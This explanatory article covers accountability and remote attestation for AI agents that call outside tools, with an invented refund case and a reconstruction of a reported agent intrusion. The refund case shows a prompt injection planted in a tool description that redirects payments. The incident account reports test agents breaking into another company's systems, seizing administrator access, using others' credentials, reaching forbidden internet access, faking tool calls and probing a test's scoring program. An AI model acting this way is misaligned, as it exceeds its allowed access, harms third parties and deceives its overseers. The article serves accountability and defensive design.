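# Proving where AI agents run and keeping accountability across tool providers

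## Who takes part when an AI agent uses outside tools?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions with limited human direction. It may book a flight, change a database record or pay a refund. To act beyond its own software, it calls tools, which are outside programs and services such as a payment service or an order database. The model, the machines it runs on and the tools often come from different companies, so anyone trying to establish what the agent did, where it ran and who is responsible needs records from several organisations.

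*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes into new input. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, a memory and other modules. Together they run in a loop of planning a step, taking it and observing the outcome. A language model on its own only produces text, so when an agent "pays a refund", the model writes a short text that names a payment tool and an amount, and the harness sends the request, often from a machine that belongs to a different company.

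### The parties

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines most of the parties and discusses what each can see. The user is the person or group that gives the agent its instructions. Users see the agent's replies and whatever else the application displays, and they can change or withdraw their instructions. They can block a single action only if the application asks first.

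The operator runs the agent and offers it to users (Chan and colleagues, like some laws, use the term "deployer"). The agent's inputs and outputs pass through the operator's systems, so the operator can see more than any other party. It also has most of the control, since it picks the model, connects the tools, sets the limits and can switch the agent off. But it can't see what happens inside each tool. For example, an operator knows that a payment service accepted a request, but must rely on the service to report what happened next. The operator's own records may also be incomplete because, as Chan and colleagues note, it may choose not to collect or store inputs out of respect for its users' privacy.

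The model provider trains the language model and usually serves it to others over a network. Chan and colleagues' term "deployer" can cover both the model provider and the operator, but the provider's contract and records are often separate from the operator's. Each time the harness asks for the next step, it normally sends the model the conversation so far, including tool descriptions and earlier results, so the provider receives much of the agent's work as text. How much of that text the provider keeps depends on the contract. In 2024 Chan and colleagues reported that some cloud companies offered certain customers model access without logging, and that Google's version still held logs for 72 hours. A model provider can update the model, filter requests or close an account, but it cannot reverse a payment.

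The compute provider owns or manages the machines on which the agent runs. It knows which customer rented which machines and how heavily they were used, and it can turn them off. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could notice very large deployments of agents from the resources they consume, though this would reveal little about what any one agent did. The provider may also be able to read a running program's memory, depending on the hardware. A trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's other software, is designed to prevent this.

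A tool provider runs a tool and sees only the calls to it. A payment company, for example, sees a payment order but not the complaint that led to it. A provider can refuse a call, change what its tool does, or rewrite the description agents use to choose it. Tool providers have their own reasons to keep logs, such as preventing abuse. Chan and colleagues expect those logs to give more insight into the tool's effects, and the operator's logs to be more useful for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

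Sub-agents are agents that another agent starts to do part of a task. They are software and cannot be held accountable, but they can add parties, because a sub-agent may use its own tools and another company's model. Stopping the first agent may leave its sub-agents running. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field lacked methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

One company may fill several of these roles. Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its own products, which made it an operator of models it had not developed. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it on a home computer is the user, operator and compute provider at once, and outside companies see only the tool calls. In other cases, several organisations may each run agents that interact with one another. Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation can govern a whole system only while every agent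 in it is its own. It can no longer do so once others deploy agents into a shared environment, and on the open internet there is no central authority to take its place.

### One tool call, from request to result

Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a published standard for messages between agents and tools. When the MCP project released a new version of the standard on 28 July 2026, it counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads measure use only loosely because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but the standard is clearly widely used.

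Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application that contains the agent, and in most commercial settings the operator runs it. The host creates one client for each tool server, and that client connects only to that server. The server offers the tools and typically belongs to a tool provider, although it can also run on the operator's own machine. The host keeps the full conversation history. By design, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

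The example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is a weather look-up, and it runs as follows.

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns a name (`get_weather`), a description in ordinary language and the form that the arguments must take, in this case a city name or zip code. The list in the example carries a lifetime of 300,000 milliseconds, so a client may reuse it for five minutes before asking again.
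2. The host places the descriptions in the model's input together with the user's request. The model picks `get_weather` and fills in "New York".
3. The client sends the server a call with the tool's name and the argument. Each request also carries the protocol version, the client's capabilities and the name and version of the client software. When the call travels over the web, the method and the tool's name stand in the headers as well, where a gateway (a checkpoint that allows or refuses calls) can read them without opening the message.
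4. The server does the work and returns a result: 72°F, partly cloudy, no error. If it needs something more first, such as a confirmation from the user, it returns a request for that input, and the client repeats the call under a new number with the answer attached.
5. The client hands the result to the host, the model reads it, and the loop continues.

A call that needed confirmation leaves two requests in the log for a single action, so the number of requests can exceed the number of actions. The required fields don't include the user's original instruction or the model's reason for choosing the tool. The protocol has also had no sessions since the July 2026 version. To connect one call with the next, a server has to issue its own handle, such as a basket number in a web shop, which the model then passes back as an ordinary argument. Unless the tool provider has done this or can match the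 caller's credentials, its log doesn't show which calls belong together.

The protocol's documents use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and much of what affects accountability is only recommended. A person should be able to refuse a tool call. According to Model Context Protocol, clients should log tool usage for audit purposes. A server's list of tools may change, and a server that supports change notices should send one when this happens, but only to clients that have subscribed. An operator can therefore meet MCP's requirements and still have no log and no warning that a tool has changed.

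### Proving a claim to a distant party

Anyone who controls an ordinary log can edit it, so most methods for proving what an agent ran or did rely on a few cryptographic techniques.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a value of fixed length, called the hash. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the hash to a fingerprint of the file. The hash depends on the file's entire contents, so in practice changing one comma in a tool's description changes the hash. With an approved function, it is computationally infeasible to find two different files with the same hash. An operator that has stored the hash of an approved file can later check whether the file has changed, but this check does not show whether the file was safe to begin with.

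A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. Only the private key can make the signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a signature gives the recipient evidence to show a third party that the claimed signer did sign, and a way to detect any later change to the data. Both depend on keeping the private key secret, since a thief who has it can sign as its owner. A valid signature also doesn't show that the data is true, because a company can sign a false record.

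Old signatures remain valid, so a machine that somebody tampered with in April could still present in June a statement it signed in March, when it was in good order. To prevent this, the checking party sends a nonce, a fresh and unpredictable number that the machine must include in what it signs. If the signed statement contains that number, the machine signed it after the number was sent. The facts in the statement may still be older, for instance if the machine recorded them at start-up and signed them weeks later.

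Remote attestation uses hashes, signatures and often a nonce to let hardware make a signed statement about the software on a machine. The usual vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force from 2023 that engineers know as RFC 9334. It is an informational document and has no standing as an internet standard, but its names for the roles are useful:

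- The attester is the machine or component that produces claims about itself, which the document calls evidence.
- The verifier compares the evidence with approved values, applies a policy and issues a result.
- The relying party acts on the result, for example by releasing data or accepting a call.

Birkholz and colleagues compare one arrangement to using a passport. A citizen (the attester) shows a birth certificate to the passport agency (the verifier), receives a passport and presents it at an immigration desk (the relying party). Officers there trust the agency rather than examining the birth certificate themselves, just as a relying party trusts its verifier. The verifier must also trust somebody, usually the manufacturer that put the signing key into the hardware. One organisation may hold more than one of these roles, so it matters who runs the verifier.

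### An invented case: forty refunds

In this invented example, an online retailer runs an agent that handles refunds. The agent uses a language model from one company and runs on a cloud company's machines, and the contract requires both the agent and the model to stay in EU data centres. The agent reaches its three tools through MCP: the retailer's own order database, an address-lookup server run by an outside firm, and a payment provider that transfers money to whichever account the call specifies. A manager at the retailer read the three tool descriptions and approved them. The agent may pay refunds below €200 without asking a person, and it starts no sub-agents.

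Some weeks later, the description of the address tool changes. It now includes an instruction to send refunds to the account number that the tool returns with each address. The retailer's software fetches the updated list, the model reads the instruction as part of its input, and the agent follows it. Forty customers have sent back the same €120 coat. The agent looks up each order, checks each address and sends all 40 refunds, €4,800 in total, to a single account that belongs to none of them.

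When the customers complain, the retailer opens its log and finds 38 refunds, worth €4,560. Two more, worth €240, are missing, and the retailer cannot detect this from the log. It also cannot tell from its own records whether someone at the address firm changed the description on purpose or an intruder did. The payment provider has a full count of the payments but has never seen the address tool's description. The firm that served the new description has no record of any payment.

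| Party | Role | What its own records show |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Users | Their refund requests, and no money received |
| Retailer | Operator | 38 refund calls with the account number in each; the three descriptions as the manager approved them; nothing about the later change |
| Retailer's order database | Tool (the retailer is its own tool provider) | 40 order look-ups, each for a real order of €120; no payments |
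| Model company | Model provider | The changed description and the refund calls that the model wrote, if the company stored them; under a no-logging contract, possibly nothing |
| Cloud company | Compute provider | Which machines the retailer rented, in which data centre and for how long; nothing about refunds |
| Address-lookup firm | Tool provider | 40 address queries and, if it keeps old versions, the date and wording of the change; no payments |
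| Payment provider | Tool provider | 40 transfers of €120 to one account, all under the retailer's credentials; no reason for any of them |

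## Why is it hard to say who answers for what the agent did?

The customers in the refund case want an explanation and €120 each, but they may get neither for any of three reasons. Nobody may be able to establish what happened, which is a failure of evidence. The records may be complete, but each company can show that it could not have prevented the loss on its own, which is a failure of control. Or everyone may know who caused the loss and could have stopped it, but nobody can make that party explain itself or pay, which is a failure of remedy.

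Better records solve only the problem of missing evidence. Suppose the address firm kept the old versions of its tool description, and they show that its director planted the instruction. The customers still recover nothing from the firm if it has no assets and the director has left the country. Customers can also get their money back without anyone learning what went wrong. The retailer might repay everyone the next morning to protect its reputation but never find out why the refunds went astray, so the same thing could happen again.

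### Many hands

This problem is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of "many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he argued, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. He rejected automatically holding the most senior officials responsible, because they often had no part in the routine that did the damage. He also rejected spreading responsibility over the whole organisation, because that hides differences in what people did. For Thompson, officials are responsible for an outcome to the extent that their own acts or omissions helped to cause it. Ignorance and compulsion can excuse them, but ignorance caused by negligence does not.

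By that test, the retailer's manager, who approved the three tool descriptions but did not know that one had changed, has an excuse only if that ignorance was reasonable. That depends partly on whether the manager's job included subscribing to MCP's change notices.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the argument to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, partly because of faulty software. Besides many hands, she described three barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, so no one seems to be at fault; they blame the computer; and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming responsibility for what the products do. Such disclaimers can defeat a claim even when the records are perfect. Nissenbaum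 also separated accountability from the duty to compensate, since a company can pay a victim without anyone explaining the fault.

When responsibility is unclear, people may blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the human nearest an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology, despite having had little control over it. One of her cases was the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disengaged and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice. In the refund case, the manager is the obvious candidate because no one else's name is on an approval. But the nearest person is sometimes at fault, as the manager would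 be if they had the power to freeze the descriptions and ignored a warning to do so.

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh extended the argument from people within organisations to companies in a supply chain. Data flows link these companies, and the outcome depends on how their services work together. Each company can see its neighbours in the chain, but beyond some point it can't see who else is involved. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call this limit the accountability horizon. The retailer, for example, knows the address firm but may not know where that firm gets its data. Bargaining power also matters, because a small operator that buys a large provider's service on standard terms may have to answer for a component it can neither inspect nor change.

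In a framework published in August 2026 for Australia's industry department, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow agreed rules, though their interests may conflict. In open environments, any governance comes from many separate bodies.

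Risks accumulate from one tier to the next, while the controls move out of the deploying organisation's reach and come to depend on shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action. The framework identifies who can act on each risk, but for some risks no existing actor can. In those cases, an investigator could have every record and still find that nobody had enough control to be at fault.

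The framework is less useful for the refund case because it focuses on failures between two or more agents. The case looks like singular governance because the retailer has only one agent and governs it alone, but the harm came through another company's tool. An operator that counted only agents, and not the outside tools they use, would overestimate its control.

### What agents add to outsourcing

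Anita Srinivasan, writing as a law student on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, argues that agents pose a different problem from subcontractors, who may also hire others the customer never meets. A coordinating agent may hand part of a task to another company's agent, which calls a third company's, without any person choosing that combination. The operator may not know which agents took part. Unless someone recorded the instructions and data passed at each hand-off, an injured person can hardly show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the fault.

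How much of this applies depends on how the operator set up its agent. The retailer's agent could decide when to call the address tool, but it could not look for a fourth tool, so the retailer knew in advance which tools it might use. Srinivasan's argument is stronger for agents that can find new services or pass work to agents their operator has never heard of.

Even with a fixed list, a tool's content can change. Ordinary suppliers also change their products without notice, but a buyer would normally have to act on the change before it caused harm. In the refund case, one new sentence redirected the payments without anyone at the retailer having to read it.

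Unlike a human subcontractor, a sub-agent is not a legal person, so it cannot sign a contract, give evidence or pay damages. The injured party has to turn to the company that runs it. That is easy when the same company runs both the sub-agent and the agent that called it. When different companies run them, the only link between the two companies may be a software call, with no contract that covers the task.

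Speed makes it less realistic to assume that a supervisor could have stepped in. An agent can issue forty refunds before anyone looks at the first. This problem is not new either. Srinivasan herself cites automated trading as an earlier field in which people struggled to trace responsibility after losses had spread. Agents therefore mostly intensify existing problems. The new problem is that work can now pass from one company to another without any person having decided that it should.

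One reply is that the operator should answer for its agent. The retailer picked the model, connected the tools, set the €200 limit and profits from the service. If it had let the agent use any tool it could find, that would also have been its choice. California already bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The reply is convincing as far as the customers are concerned. They bought a coat from the retailer, have never heard of the address firm, and should not have to investigate a supply chain to get €120 back.

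Making the operator answer first settles the customers' claim but helps the retailer less. Once the retailer has repaid the customers, it will want the money back from whoever changed the description, and for that it needs evidence from a firm that may prefer to say nothing. The companies still have to argue among themselves over evidence and control. If small operators always pay and can never recover the money, the companies best placed to prevent the harm have little reason to do so.

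### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI says the attack was unintended. Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators have all published accounts, which show what each of them could reconstruct.

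According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts. The company reported the attack to law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was behind the attack, but not which model the agents used. OpenAI (2026) publicly identified its own models as the source five days later. The dates below come from the two companies, mostly from the technical report OpenAI released on 26 August.

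| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board in an internal software store, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to agents in an ExploitGym test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator control of the store, and OpenAI takes it offline |
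| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and responds |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it, with the attacker's model still unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the incident affected its own data |
| 19 July | A separate alert at OpenAI leads to another ExploitGym run; nothing yet points to Hugging Face |
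| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models carried out the attack |

So on 17 July, OpenAI was asking Hugging Face about the attack as a worried customer, although OpenAI's own agents had carried it out. The link emerged three days later, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after finding that an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also come across the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Neither company's records had been enough to establish the connection publicly until they were compared with the other's.

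**How many actions were there?** The usual figure is about 17,600. Brian Kuan, for example, uses it in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* to argue for better agent logs. He has a commercial interest in that argument, because he wrote a logging package and plans to fund the work through a hosted service. But the figure matches its source, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline dated 27 July. Hugging Face's accompanying animated replay gives the exact count as 17,613.

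But the figure covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the true total could be higher. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the timeline's summary, which describes the actions as those the company was able to recover between 9 and 13 July, in about 6,280 clusters. On 16 July Hugging Face wrote of analysing the "full attacker action log", but by 27 July it said that it had retrieved only some of the agent's logs. The count also doesn't measure the damage. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), and the only customer content that the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the test.

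Hugging Face worked mainly from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. The machine belonged to neither company and was being run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs while it was stopping the intrusion, then matched them against its own platform's records. It first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to an open model on its own machines, and reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

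OpenAI had records that Hugging Face could not see. It gave some of them to two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the three found over six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

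Hugging Face's timeline refers throughout to "the agent", which Hugging Face inferred was trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI said much the same in July, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face could see which files the agents took, but the agents' stated reasons were in OpenAI's transcripts.

OpenAI's records also had gaps. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board between 7 and 13 July. Resets had erased parts of many transcripts, and individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate when each one happened. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of their tool calls, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The fakes the investigators found were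 small experiments and easy to spot.

The copy of the message board dated from 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the software store and wiped the earlier messages from the working system. OpenAI says it preserved the old system's storage.

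There was also far more material than three people could read in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators found no deliberate deception by the analysis agents, but were not confident that they would have noticed it.

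**Who had control?** This is easier to answer than in the refund case. OpenAI built the models, ran the agents, chose the safeguards and could stop the test. The problem of many hands arose mostly inside the company. One team had seen the message board in May, and in June on-call staff advised against stopping the test. The leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages before the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The on-call staff could be blamed because their advice is on record, which would make them crumple zones in Elish's sense. But OpenAI had also given many agents the same login to the software store, which let them use it as a message board.

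**What remedy followed?** OpenAI published an explanation, worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and gave Hugging Face's security team access to its models for defence. The measures it listed on 21 July did not include compensation. Schneier on Security asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compared the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. A reader replied that intent would be hard to prove because the facts looked more like recklessness. Even with the source known and much of the evidence public, it was unclear whether anyone would face legal consequences.

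The explanation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigators could examine, and it could redact non-public information from their report. Their review did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation worked. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI was forthcoming and that, apart from redactions noted in their report, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they had a reason to be careful, since harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

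### Five questions for an investigator

An investigator needs answers to five questions to establish what an agent did and who could have prevented it. A claim against any of the companies will usually depend on those answers, although the answers can't force anyone to pay.

1. **What ran?** In the Hugging Face case, about 95% of the agents used an internal research model and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, both without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Hugging Face could not determine this from its own records. The retailer knows which model it ordered, but would need further evidence to prove which model and which version of its own software handled the refunds.
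2. **Where did it run?** OpenAI's agents started on its test machines, gained control of the Modal customer's machine and from there reached Hugging Face's systems, so the answer changed during the attack. In the refund case, the cloud company's records cover the machines that the retailer rented. They may not cover the model, which another company provides.
3. **Which tools could it use?** OpenAI meant its agents to install software packages from the internal store and gave them no direct internet access. What they could actually reach was far wider. The retailer permitted exactly three tools, and its agent never called a fourth, but one of the three no longer matched the description that the manager had approved.
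4. **On whose authority did it act?** OpenAI staff started the test, but agents assigned much of the later work to one another. Wijk and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. The agents also used other people's credentials, so a valid login did not mean that its owner had approved anything. The retailer's agent used the retailer's own credentials and stayed below the €200 limit, yet nobody at the retailer had approved the account that received the money.
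5. **What did it do?** Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions and cannot say how many are missing. The retailer's log contains 38 refunds, and only the payment provider's records reveal that there were 40.

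## How can an operator prove what software the agent is running?

The retailer in the refund case says its agent ran the approved program, but its staff could have edited the version number in the log, and the cloud company's records show only which machines it rented out. A payment provider or a court may want evidence the retailer could not have written. Remote attestation provides some, because a processor signs a statement about the software it loaded.

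In an ordinary cloud, that statement would soon be unreliable, because the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into virtual machines for several customers, can read and change the memory of all of them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to prevent this. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD protects an entire virtual machine. The chip encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and the hardware detects attempts to swap that memory or restore old contents. The cloud company can still switch the machine off. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead work at Confidential.ai, which makes attestation software, so they have an interest in the technology, but they are frank about its limits.

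### From start-up to an accepted payment order

Suppose the retailer runs its refund agent in such a virtual machine, and the payment provider accepts refund orders only from the approved program. The provider is then both verifier and relying party. The procedure has seven steps on AMD chips and is much the same on Intel and Arm chips.

1. The retailer builds the start-up files, computes the measurement they should produce and gives it to the payment provider. Anyone who rebuilds the files from the same source code must get identical bytes. Even a build date stored in one file would change the measurement.
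2. The cloud company starts the virtual machine. A small security processor on the chip, separate from the main cores, hashes each block of memory as it loads and updates the measurement: new measurement = SHA-384(old measurement, hash of the block, its address, its type, its permissions). SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Because each value feeds into the next, changing one byte or loading the same blocks in another order gives a different final value.
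3. The payment provider sends a nonce. The virtual machine requests a report and supplies 64 bytes of its own to go into it. These can be a hash of the nonce together with the public key for the encrypted connection. The nonce shows that the report is new, and the key shows that the connection ends inside the attested machine.
4. The security processor signs the report, which is about a kilobyte long. It derives the signing key from secrets that AMD fixed in the chip during manufacture and from the version of the chip's firmware.
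5. The payment provider follows the certificates from the chip's key to a key for that family of processors and from there to AMD's root key. It needs its own trusted copy of the root key, since somebody on the network could substitute a false one. It also checks AMD's list of revoked certificates.
6. The provider reads the report. The measurement must equal the expected one, debugging mode must be off, the firmware must be recent enough, and the 64 bytes must match. If only the signature is right, the provider has learned that a genuine AMD chip is running something else.
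7. If everything matches, the provider accepts refund orders over that connection. The retailer could use the same check to protect its payment password, by releasing the key that decrypts it only to a machine that passes.

The virtual machine is already running by the sixth step. Asad and colleagues describe how the retailer can also sign the expected measurement in advance, so that the security processor refuses to start a machine whose measurement doesn't match.

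With this procedure, the retailer and the payment provider no longer need to trust the cloud company's administrators or its hypervisor. They must instead trust AMD's chips, firmware and handling of keys, and still trust whoever holds the hardware not to attack it physically. Researchers have already extracted the secret behind the signing keys on one generation of AMD chips, which is enough to forge reports.

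A measurement is just a number, so the payment provider also needs to be able to inspect the software behind it. Otherwise, it has to take the retailer's word that the software is a sensible refund program. Apple addressed this problem in Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. When it announced the service in June 2024, Apple promised to publish the software of every production release and to enter each measurement in a public log. Outside researchers can examine the published software, and the phone encrypts each request so that only servers with a listed measurement can read it. Users still have to trust Apple a great deal, however, because it designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service.

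### Which parts of an agent a report can cover

According to Asad and colleagues, the measurement taken when a machine starts up typically covers the firmware, the core of the operating system, a small initial file system, the start-up options and the processor's initial state. It leaves out whatever the machine loads later, such as files on disk and code from the network. That includes most of what determines an agent's behavior. The harness is an ordinary program on disk, the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and staff may edit the instructions every week.

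Operators commonly extend the measurement in one of two ways. The start-up options can include a hash of the whole disk, which the operating system uses to reject altered files. Alternatively, the measured program can hash the later files itself, list the hashes in a document and put that document's hash in the report's 64-byte data field. The second method works only if the measured program computes and records the hashes correctly, so someone has to have read its code.

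| Part of the agent | How a report can cover it | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | In the start-up files, or on a disk with a known hash | Its working memory; an intruder may also exploit a flaw while it runs |
| Model weights | The harness hashes the files before loading them | Another company may serve the model, in which case the operator has no files to hash |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | The harness hashes the text | The conversation, stored memories and everything else the model reads |
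| Tool list | The harness hashes the names and descriptions | The descriptions on the tool provider's server, and what the tool does |

It helps to keep these hashes separate. If the operator combines them into one value, even a small edit to the system prompt changes that value, and the verifier can't tell whether somebody corrected a typo or replaced the model.

In the refund case, the approved software was running throughout. Reports from before and after the address tool's description changed would have contained the same start-up measurement, because the approved harness itself fetched updated tool lists. The change would have shown up only if the harness had hashed every new list and someone had compared that hash with the approved list's hash.

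The retailer also buys its model from another company. The retailer's report can show which program sent the requests and which address that program used, but not which weights produced the answers. The model company would have to supply its own report to show that.

### When a verifier accepts an old report

The procedure depends on the verifier carrying out each check. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) found a fault in Project Veraison, open-source verifier software written as a reference for other developers. He tested it with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that produces a signed record, called a quote, of what a machine loaded. He used a software imitation of a TPM, but this doesn't affect the finding because the fault was in Veraison's code.

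Veraison sent a nonce, and the machine signed it as part of the quote. The Veraison module for these quotes checked the signature and the recorded start-up values but never compared the nonce in the quote with the one Veraison had sent. Another part of the software copied the current session's nonce into the final result, so a relying party could easily assume that the module had compared the two. When Sokolov submitted an old quote in a new session, Veraison approved it.

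Without that comparison, the nonce does not protect against replay. An intruder who had copied one valid quote from the retailer's machine could replace the harness and keep sending the old quote, and the payment provider would keep accepting refund orders. A replayed quote could still help an investigator who has other evidence of when the machine signed it, but it does not justify accepting a new payment order.

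Sokolov also read the code of four other Veraison modules. One, also for TPMs, had the same omission, although he did not run it. The other three, including the one for AMD's protected virtual machines, compared the nonces. His repair added one line of code to make the quote's nonce available and a short rule to compare it with the session's. The same quote then passed in its own session and failed in a later one.

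He reported the fault on 28 June 2026. A proposed fix followed on 10 July, and one of Veraison's maintainers approved it. The fix makes the nonce available and adds tests for replayed quotes, but it does not include Sokolov's comparison rule. Anyone who uses the module should therefore check that their own settings make the comparison.

### An attested agent with unattested tools

Suppose an attested agent calls five tools that provide no attestation. The agent's report identifies the program that made the calls, and if that program keeps a record, the record may also show what answers came back. Nothing shows what software produced those answers or whether the tools did what they claimed. It would be misleading to describe the whole system as attested, because there is evidence for only one of its six programs, which may run on six different companies' machines.

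Even a single machine may need more than one report. Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which the main processor's report does not cover. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a setup where the verifier receives one report from the Intel processor about the virtual machine and another from the NVIDIA GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after the checks succeed. The relying party therefore has to trust both Intel and NVIDIA.

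Standard formats can carry such evidence together. The Entity Attestation Token can hold one component's claims inside another's, and the Conceptual Message Wrapper, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in July 2026, groups several pieces of evidence into one message. But grouping reports does not show that they describe the same system, because an operator could pair a report on its own virtual machine with one on a well-configured GPU somewhere else. To rule this out, each report should contain the same nonce, and the components should confirm one another's keys.

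Most of this evidence also dates from start-up. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft the US research organisation released for public comment, sorts evidence into three layers: the platform (the TEE and its firmware), the stored application, and the state of the system while it runs. Attestation at start-up is well established, but attestation during operation "remains largely undefined", according to the draft's introductory page, MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*. Better evidence about running software would help against an intruder who alters the harness in memory. But it might well have shown nothing wrong in the refund case, where the operating system and the harness both worked as designed and the only change was a sentence in the model's input.

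The address firm could attest its own server. If the measured files had included the tool description, the new sentence would have changed the measurement, and the retailer's harness could have refused to connect. If the server had instead read its descriptions from a database, the measurement would have stayed the same.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes that the tool provider check what the agent is running. The organisation that runs the agent issues it with an identity token that lists the approved model and tools and includes a hash of the system prompt. Each request then carries a signed report of what the agent is running at that moment, and the tool provider compares the report with the token. An ordinary password would not reveal a swapped model, because the agent would still have the right password.

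Nguyen and Husain tested the idea with 14 kinds of attack on agents built on five different models. Without defences, the agents never stopped an attack that replaced the approved model, because the replacement did the job. With the configuration check, the system stopped all of these attacks. The share of attacks stopped rose from 27% to 100% for those that altered the system prompt, and from 43% to 84% across all 14 kinds. The overall figure includes gains from identity checks and from rules on what agents may do, and Nguyen and Husain worked out some of the results by reasoning instead of running the tests. The system stopped 51% of attacks that hid instructions in data, which is how the refund agent went wrong, without defences and 52% with them.

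These tests were simulations in which all the organisations ran inside one computer process, the configuration checks were simple comparisons within that process, and no hardware signed anything. In a real deployment, the report would come from the caller's own machine, so ATI could catch a careless change on an uncompromised machine but not a false report from a machine that an attacker controls. Hardware attestation could detect some of these false reports, but Nguyen and Husain have not built it.

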